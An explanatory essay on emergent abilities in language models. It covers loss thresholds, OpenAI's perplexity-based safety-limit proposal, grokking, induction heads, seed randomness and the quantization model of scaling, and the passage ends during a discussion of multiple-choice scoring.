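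In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, therefore put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis. This loss would not necessarily predict test performance, because success on a question depends on the model's loss on that particular answer, whereas pretraining loss is an average over all the training text. Of two models with the same average, one could be good at news reports and the other at mathematics. A larger model might also cope better than a smaller one with questions unlike anything in its training text.

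### Models of different sizes on one curve

Du and colleagues trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks, six in each language. All the models had the same training text, basic design and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

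On each benchmark, the points for the three models fell on a single curve. Checkpoints of the 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models with the same loss got about the same score, though the smaller model needed far more training text to reach that loss. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute instead, each model's points formed a separate curve on most tasks.

They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens each. This was a useful check because a copy saved halfway through a run differs slightly from a finished model, since developers adjust the training settings to suit the planned end of the run. The finished models also largely fell on shared curves.

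Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks, which test factual recall, common sense, reading comprehension and understanding of what pronouns refer to. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), the main models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these four.

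The four benchmarks are two kinds of test in two languages, all measured on the same three training runs, which makes their shared threshold less remarkable. It is still odd that scores on multiple-choice exams and written mathematics problems start to improve at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that the reason is the difficulty of the tests. They point to RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt. Scores on RACE improved from the start. If small models failed MMLU only because they could not handle the format, they should fail RACE too.

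### Chance level under three metrics

If the choice of metric caused the bend, the bend should disappear under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the average probability that models assigned to the correct option and the Brier score. The average probability rose above chance at about the same loss as accuracy did.

This result is hard to explain away. On these exams, the right answer is equally often A, B, C or D. A model whose answers don't depend on the question therefore gives the right option an average probability of 0.25, whether it always puts all its probability on A or spreads it evenly. Becoming less overconfident can't change that average, but slowly learning to favour the right answers would raise it, even before accuracy improved.

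The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a drop in overconfidence could explain that, as it could with LaMDA. The score, summed over four options, is 1.5 for a model that is always certain of A and 0.75 for one that gives every option 0.25, although neither model's predictions depend on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count 0.75 as chance, and the models did no better than that until they reached the threshold.

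Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps disappear. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, the chance level is 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beats chance by that measure, so the ability to pick the right option would still appear only in that model. This directly answers the critique's best evidence on multiple choice, but it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the scores.

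(A Brier score worse than chance does not prove ignorance by itself. A model that picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, always with a probability of 0.99, scores about 0.39 on this scale, when guessing scores 0.25. But its accuracy would reveal what it knew, and the small LaMDA models had accuracies near chance as well.)

Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems. These problems take several steps of reasoning, and a model gets credit only for an exactly correct final answer, so compounding errors could still explain why the scores stay flat for so long.

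### Emergence redefined

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write the score, measured from chance, as

score = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f grows as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters, N:

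loss = E + (N₀ / N)^α

E is again the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. Putting the two together gives the model size at which the ability should appear:

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

The 2022 definition, which is based on model size, is then a special case of the definition based on loss. The newer definition also explains why the threshold size differs so much between model families, since a developer who trains on more text reaches the loss threshold η with a smaller model.

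A threshold in loss is only a rough guide to model size, because α is small. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no E, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 to about 5.1 billion. An error of 0.1 in the threshold can therefore nearly double the predicted size, though these figures are only illustrative because they come from different training data.

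Like the 2022 definition, this one sets no condition on how steeply the score must rise. Du and colleagues still claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, since nobody can find η by extending the flat part of the curve. They also warn that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

### A bend is not a break

The curves bend at a pretraining loss of 2.2, but Du and colleagues report no discontinuity, meaning a jump in the score at a single value of the loss. They describe scores as climbing gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, and their formula allows the score to start at zero at the threshold and grow from there.

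Even the bend could be a smooth curve that the test is too coarse to resolve. A guessing model's score has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 questions, and about 1.2 points on the 1,346 C-Eval questions that Du and colleagues used. If an ability began to grow well before the threshold but had added only a few tenths of a point by then, the model's score would still look like guessing.

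The curve for the mathematics problems could bend without any threshold. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the probability of getting each step right rises evenly as loss falls, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The share of problems solved is then 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Someone looking at the graph would probably place a threshold near the third point, although the probability of getting each step right rises steadily throughout.

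In this experiment, the small models seem to have made little or no hidden progress on multiple-choice exams, contrary to the critique's premise that the probability of the right answer rises gradually all along. Once progress begins, however, it is gradual, which is consistent with the critique, and a laboratory could observe it by testing copies of a model during training.

### Other training data and other tokenizers

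A loss of 2.2 has no special meaning outside these training runs. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so values for models trained on different data are not directly comparable.

Dividing the loss per token by the average number of bytes per token corrects for differences between tokenizers. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another averages 5, a loss of 0.80 per token with the first is equivalent to 1.00 with the second, because both equal 0.20 per byte. The choice of text also affects the loss, since ordinary prose is harder to predict than, say, lists of dates, but there is no equally simple correction for it.

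Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two other families, LLaMA and the openly available Pythia models. They read LLaMA's losses and scores off published graphs. Within each family, models of different sizes mostly followed the same curve of score against loss. The exception was the largest of the four LLaMA models, which has 65 billion parameters. During the first tenth of its training, it did worse than smaller models at the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed the plotted lines.

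The threshold cannot be confirmed with Pythia or LLaMA, because the largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta did not release the intermediate LLaMA checkpoints needed for the test. There is therefore evidence from three model families that models with equal loss get equal scores, but from only one that scores rise above chance at a particular loss.

Models with equal loss can score differently if their training text or architecture differs. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that low loss did not guarantee good in-context learning when the training text was different, and Tay and colleagues, who found that models with different architectures and the same loss could perform differently after finetuning. The two Basque versions of Llama 2, which had similar losses but different test scores, fit the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that models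 trained on the same text learn things in roughly the same order, so the loss shows how far along they are, but that training on different text changes the order.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats loss as the main measure of progress in the company's most advanced models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

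Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then bring out the latent ones. He notes that benchmarks become outdated, and that nobody would test GPT-2 on today's exams, but every model can predict text. OpenAI therefore measures how well its base models, which have only been pretrained, predict a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training.

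The essay links these losses to abilities. The middle column converts each loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability on the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4: productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.45 | "Transformative" abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
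| About 0.76 | 0.47 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The mathematical results came from problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He also doesn't know what will appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for it today.

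*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a fit of two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the earlier one.

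Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and less to automation. He is more worried that if models can suddenly solve old problems in mathematics, they might also suddenly solve problems in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, who now works at OpenAI, summarised the danger as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas.

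Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of a model's written chain of thought. He also wants shared standards for evaluating the models and for attacking the arguments that they are safe, ready by the time anyone first uses them. He doesn't suggest a number for the first limit or, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, a date.

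### Thresholds named afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the graph's vertical axis, as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Pachocki had already admitted much the same. The admission weakens his case for reading the losses as thresholds, because for any series of models one can note which model first showed each ability and look up that model's loss.

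The numbers are also less exact than they look. OpenAI saw the mathematical results after switching to a model with a loss of about 0.76, so any threshold could lie anywhere between that loss and the loss of the model it replaced. Du and colleagues could follow scores through many saved copies of the same models, whereas OpenAI's 13 models span four years of changes in training methods.

Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation between loss and ability arises because everything about the models improves over time. Almost any quantity that fell from 2022 to 2026 would correlate with the arrival of new abilities. OpenAI could separate the effect of loss from that of other improvements by giving several checkpoints of one base model, saved at different losses, the same further training and the same tests.

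Pachocki at least made the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but it would be hard to prove wrong because he does not name the abilities he expects.

Code is not fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 37% of the reducible loss if the floor were at 0.60, but only 8% if it were close to zero.

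### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2, from late 2025, has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from 2023, which is a more serious problem for using loss to measure ability. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now solve many harder coding problems. If he is right, users saw a jump in ability with GPT-5.2 even though its loss was close to that of a model almost three years older.

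Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. He could argue that the ability was latent in GPT-4 all along and that OpenAI took until 2025 to bring it out. In that case, telling what a model can do from its loss would also require knowing how good its post-training is.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress pretraining loss does not reflect. He measured the abilities of open-weight reasoning models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data.

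Ivanov is unsure whether these results carry over to companies such as OpenAI. If they do, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A cap would also give developers a strong incentive to focus on post-training, which might then advance faster than it does now.

### Code, tokenizers and a possible artifact

OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict one company's code. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because their training data makes predicting code a poor measure of their general abilities. The same problem could affect the later models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI added more code to its training mix in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the models improved at everything else.

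Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in tokenizer. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a document about its open models, GPT-4o uses the o200k tokenizer, which has roughly twice the vocabulary of the one used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would make the later models look worse than they are and might hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The switch would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

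According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Every model predicts the same text, so an unrepresentative sample would tend to shift all the scores together, and a small test set therefore doesn't obviously explain a late drop. An artifact would have to favour the 2026 models in particular, as a change in the training mix might. Losses for the same 13 models on several other kinds of text would help settle the question. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures at face value, as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains.

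### Comparing laboratories

Despite these problems, several people who work on AI safety welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure it was the right metric but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would cover that kind of progress, which a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. He noted that securities law might keep Anthropic, which had recently gone public, from doing so before mid-December.

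Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reported almost immediately that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which he described as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' results are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set and the models have the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other laboratories might need to report bits per byte and agree on different test sets.

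His claim in November was more modest than one he had made to employees in October. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that he told them Microsoft had a stronger base model than GPT-5.6 Sol's and had trained it with a quarter of the compute.

MAI-2 Base could be a good test of how much loss reveals about ability. It appears to be the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Microsoft was still post-training it in October. If the finished model is much weaker or much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, then two models with about the same loss on the same text will have quite different abilities.

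## Abrupt learning inside the network

Scoring rules, prompts and gaps between model sizes can all produce a jump in a graph. Whether the model itself changes suddenly is a separate question, and the answer may depend on what is compared. A researcher can follow one model through training and check whether a skill appears within a short part of it, or compare finished models and check whether the skill appears within a narrow range of sizes.

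Sudden learning during training and sudden improvement with model size need not occur together. Suppose every model that learns to add does so within a few hundred training steps, but the point at which this happens varies widely from run to run. Each of these runs would show a jump, but the share of finished models that can add may still grow slowly with size. The 2022 papers reported jumps across model sizes, while most experiments on the inside of networks track changes during training, so their results don't necessarily apply to the jumps in those papers.

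### Grokking

The best-understood jump happens during training. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on problems such as modular arithmetic and found that test accuracy often rose sharply long after the networks had learned to answer every training example correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the inner workings of one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the networks behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all its training sums right, while test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy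 rose to nearly 100%.

The trained network adds a and b by rotation, much like turning the hand of a dial with 113 marks by a and then by b, so that it points at the answer. The network does this at five different speeds at once and picks the number that matches all five results.

Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could look for the mechanism earlier in training. They deleted the five rotation frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training sums. They also deleted everything except those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss fell sharply only after that, as weight decay (a part of training that pushes the network's parameters towards zero)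 removed the memorised answers.

So the network had built the method before the jump. Test loss is a continuous metric, yet it did not show some 8,000 passes of progress. This supports the critics' suspicion that gradual change underlies a jump, but it also shows that a continuous metric may not be enough to detect that change.

Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had the finished network and knew which five of 56 frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Their setup also differs from language model training, since the network sees fewer than 4,000 examples thousands of times. With enough data, the gap between training and test performance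 disappears, though both losses still fall sharply at some point.

### Induction heads

A second well-studied case involves induction heads. Attention heads control how much information each token in a transformer takes from earlier ones, and an induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, the head uses the token that followed the first "Ada" to raise the probability of "Lovelace".

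*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that transformers form induction heads early in training, during a short window when their in-context learning improves dramatically. The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between tokens early and late in a text, so a scoring cut-off cannot have produced the jump. Architectural changes that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred. The researchers describe their evidence as stronger for small models and circumstantial for large ones.

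For induction heads, nobody has found a hidden build-up as long as the one in grokking. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) follows a small transformer on a task with two possible labels. Accuracy stayed at about 50% and then jumped to 99.99%. The researchers tracked how much more attention each head paid to the right label than to the wrong one. By this measure, induction heads appeared as the loss dropped. The measure explains the jump well but may give little warning of it.

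Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the model through only 19 dimensions of its parameter space, and found that three of these account for the formation of the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

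### Attention patterns in Pythia models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar events in small but real language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, which set the random starting point of training, and each run had 154 saved checkpoints.

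The first test was a single prompt that counts from 1 to 9 and then starts again from 1, stopping at 8. A model passes if it gives 9 the highest probability. All ten runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, passed, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned the task at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The same held for three more tasks, including one that requires working out who receives something in an unfinished sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to".

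Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. At the same point, several attention heads switched from attending evenly across tokens to attending to particular ones. On the counting prompt, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both heads.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the one just before it, and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the difference in performance. Evidently, the rest of the earlier network could already process the right tokens once attention supplied them.

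The change may be less abrupt than it looks, because most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens between two checkpoints, so a steady increase over that interval would look like a sudden jump. A plot of probability also hides early progress at very low values.

Artificial tasks avoid the first of these problems and suggest why the plateaus are so long. In one, a transformer had to predict 16 bits, each the parity of three out of 16 earlier bits. The loss fell in steps. The researchers examined one step and found that it occurred as two attention heads learned to attend to the three bits that one output depended on. When they biased the heads towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Most of the plateau was spent finding the relevant bits, and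 because knowing only two bits of a three-bit parity doesn't help predict it, partial progress didn't lower the loss.

Longer inputs make the search harder. In a second task, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and that of its neighbours. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. With the same kind of nudge, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of the row's length. The rule was no more complicated for longer rows, so a model's failure to learn a skill is weak evidence that the skill is complicated.

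### Hundreds of runs at each size

In the Pythia results, whether a finished model had a skill depended partly on its random seed. A scaling curve normally shows one run per size, so it cannot reveal this. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, therefore trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and to count, using 250 seeds. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

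At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, with few in between. Only the runs in the higher cluster had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs (those with accuracy above 20%) mostly grew gradually, as did their average score.

An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose a run that learns a skill scores 95% and a run that doesn't scores 5%, and that the chance of learning it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over five model sizes:

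| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 5% or 95% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 86% | 95% |

The average rises in a straight line, although no run ever scores anything like 50%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is also a 41% chance that the skill will appear at one size and vanish at a larger one. (In the remaining cases every model has the skill, or none does.)

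Zhao and colleagues found that one series of counting runs jumped while another rose almost steadily, with the same data and settings. They label each series by its seed number, but the same seed produces unrelated starting points at different model sizes, so the runs in a series are independent draws.

This explanation differs from the metric-artifact critique, which holds that researchers can recover the gradual trend by rescoring existing models. If the gradual trend is in a training run's probability of success, rescoring one run won't reveal it, because most of the evidence would have to come from runs that nobody has trained.

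Critics could object that exact match produced the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the answers. The clusters remained. This metric is continuous, but it still depends on the worst token in each answer, the same property that makes exact match so strict. Averaging over all tokens would have been more lenient, but they avoided it because errors are rare and an average would hide them.

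They got a similar result with ordinary loss on MMLU. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored at about chance or better. The larger model had no near-zero cluster at 10%. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution of MMLU loss across seeds had a single peak, while the distribution of loss on the training text had one smooth peak.

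In these runs, the models mostly learned the answer format. A score near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, means that a model isn't producing valid options, and many of the "successful" runs scored little better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that whether a model picks up the format depends on luck. It is much weaker evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or chemistry in the same way.

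Model size does have one abrupt effect. One-layer models never learned to count beyond their training lengths, however wide they were, even though they were almost perfect at those lengths. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for the task. A majority of runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably overestimate how big a model has to be.

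Luck may even explain some of the U-shaped curves that Wei considers the best evidence against the critique. As the counting models grew wider, their average accuracy fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving, but for a while fewer runs succeeded. Nobody has shown that the same thing caused the U-shaped curves of large models.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones in the 2022 dispute. The grokking network has one layer, and the Pythia models in the attention study stop at 410 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues' largest language model has 1.5 billion parameters, and they randomised only two parts of it before training it further. GPT-3, by comparison, had 175 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are elementary and that sophisticated skills in larger models may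 behave differently.

In larger models, a skill at the edge of what the model can learn may still depend on the seed. All ten runs of the bigger Pythia models learned the counting task, but this shows only that the task had become easy for them. Greater size can even make outcomes less uniform. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that require a grasp of grammatical structure. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

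*PolyPythias* (2025), which covers Pythia training runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, concludes that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This need not conflict with the clusters, because an overall score can hide variation in individual skills. If each of twenty unrelated skills were learned by half of all runs, most runs would still score between 35% and 65% overall.

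Outsiders can't settle the matter for the largest models. Training with ten seeds would cost about ten times as much as training with one, and no developer is likely to pay for that just to see how the results vary.

### The order in which skills appear

The order in which a model learns skills might be predictable even if the timing of each skill is partly random. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on 91 simple tasks during the training of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks across models.

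Copying came early, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then changing word forms (such as "run" to "running"), then translation. Multi-step arithmetic came late. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of these models had trained on quite different mixtures of text and code.

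With 91 tasks, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's position typically differs by about 16 places between two models. One could predict fairly confidently that copying will come before arithmetic, but not which of two neighbouring tasks will come first.

The result also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given share of its own best score, the agreement fell substantially. They argue, reasonably, that a weak model can pass such a threshold early while still performing poorly on the task. The shared order is therefore the order in which models reach useful accuracy, and it may partly reflect how hard it is to score well on each task under exact match.

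Many of the tasks combine simpler ones, such as translating a word and then writing it backwards. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined ability appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. Those three all involved picking out the first letter of a word, which may only show that a test of a part can have difficulties of its own.

Liu and colleagues also used a combined task's similarity to other tasks inside the network to predict how accuracy on it would develop, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average. They describe this as predicting accuracy without testing the task during training. But they computed the similarity only from prompts that the model answered correctly. Because this requires a model that can already do the task, the method can reconstruct a learning curve but not yet forecast one.

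Skills can emerge in a stable order even if the timing of each is random. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, models trained with different seeds learned the 16 outputs in different orders, but those outputs were about equally hard and equally common. Copying and multi-step arithmetic differ in both difficulty and frequency. The order probably depends on chance when skills are similar, and on difficulty and frequency when they are very different.

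### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to reconcile abrupt skills with smooth scaling laws. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A piece might be a fact or a procedure, and the model either has it or doesn't. In their theory, models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and larger models also learn pieces that are useful less often.

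They assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The share of text that needs skill number k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Let the loss be b on text whose skill the model lacks and a on text whose skill it has. The average loss of a model with the first n skills is then approximately

loss = a + c × n^(−α), with c = (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1))

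This is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so the loss follows a power law in model size with the same exponent.

To see it in numbers, let α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1. The first skill is then needed for 61% of the text, the second for 15%, the third for 7% and the eighth for just under 1%. Adding up the shares that remain unlearned gives:

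| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on text that needs skill 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0 |

Skill 8 appears all at once and lowers the average loss by less than 0.01. For language models, α is much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 in Pythia, so learning twice as many skills cuts the reducible loss by only about 6%.

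The theory also offers a reason why some scores jump and others don't. A task's score will jump if the task depends on one skill, or on several close together in the list, but will rise gradually if the skills it needs are scattered.

Michaud and colleagues built a task to match their assumptions, with 500 separate parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. As they predicted, individual problems went from unsolved to solved during training, and also as networks exceeded a certain size, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. The results across network sizes were noisier, and the researchers suspected that a network's starting point influenced which problems it learned.

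"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes that networks learn skills in discrete steps, but real text fits this theory less neatly. The paper recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. The paper suggests that predicting most tokens draws on many skills, each helping a little. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

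They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty to be at least 0.2, so the test was too imprecise to provide much evidence. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

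Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one run at each size, so even the sudden drops in loss on some tokens could be due to chance. Several seeds per size would show whether the drops recur at the same place, move around as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, or disappear.

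## Whether jumps can be predicted from smaller models

Even if the metric-artifact critique is right that models improve gradually, researchers may still be unable to predict the jumps in their scores, because a smooth curve can turn upwards just beyond the largest model anyone has tested. Even a sudden change can be easy to forecast, though, if it always occurs at the same pretraining loss.

Some forecasts are also easier than others. If small models solve a tenth of the problems, a researcher can extend the trend. In the cases that people call emergent, the small models all score at chance, so ordinary test results show no trend. The timing of the forecast matters too. A few developers have published forecasts that they say they made before training a large model. More often, researchers already have the large model's results, leave them out of the calculation and check how close the calculation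 comes. This is a fair way to test a formula, but someone who knows the results can keep adjusting the formula until it fits.

### How a score loses touch with scale

Loss is far easier to forecast than test scores, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step at which the predictability disappears. The team included Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had written the 2023 critique. They studied multiple-choice tests, where the score comes out of a short chain of calculations. The tester reads off the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option and converts it into an ordinary probability. Dividing this by the total for all the listed options gives the correct option's share:

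share = probability of the correct option / total probability of all listed options

The multiple-choice grade, here called accuracy, then depends on which option has the largest share.

The probability of the correct option can rise steadily while the answer turns from right to wrong. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model doubles the probability of the correct one but multiplies its rival's by five:

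| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the rival | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the correct option | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Correct option's share | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

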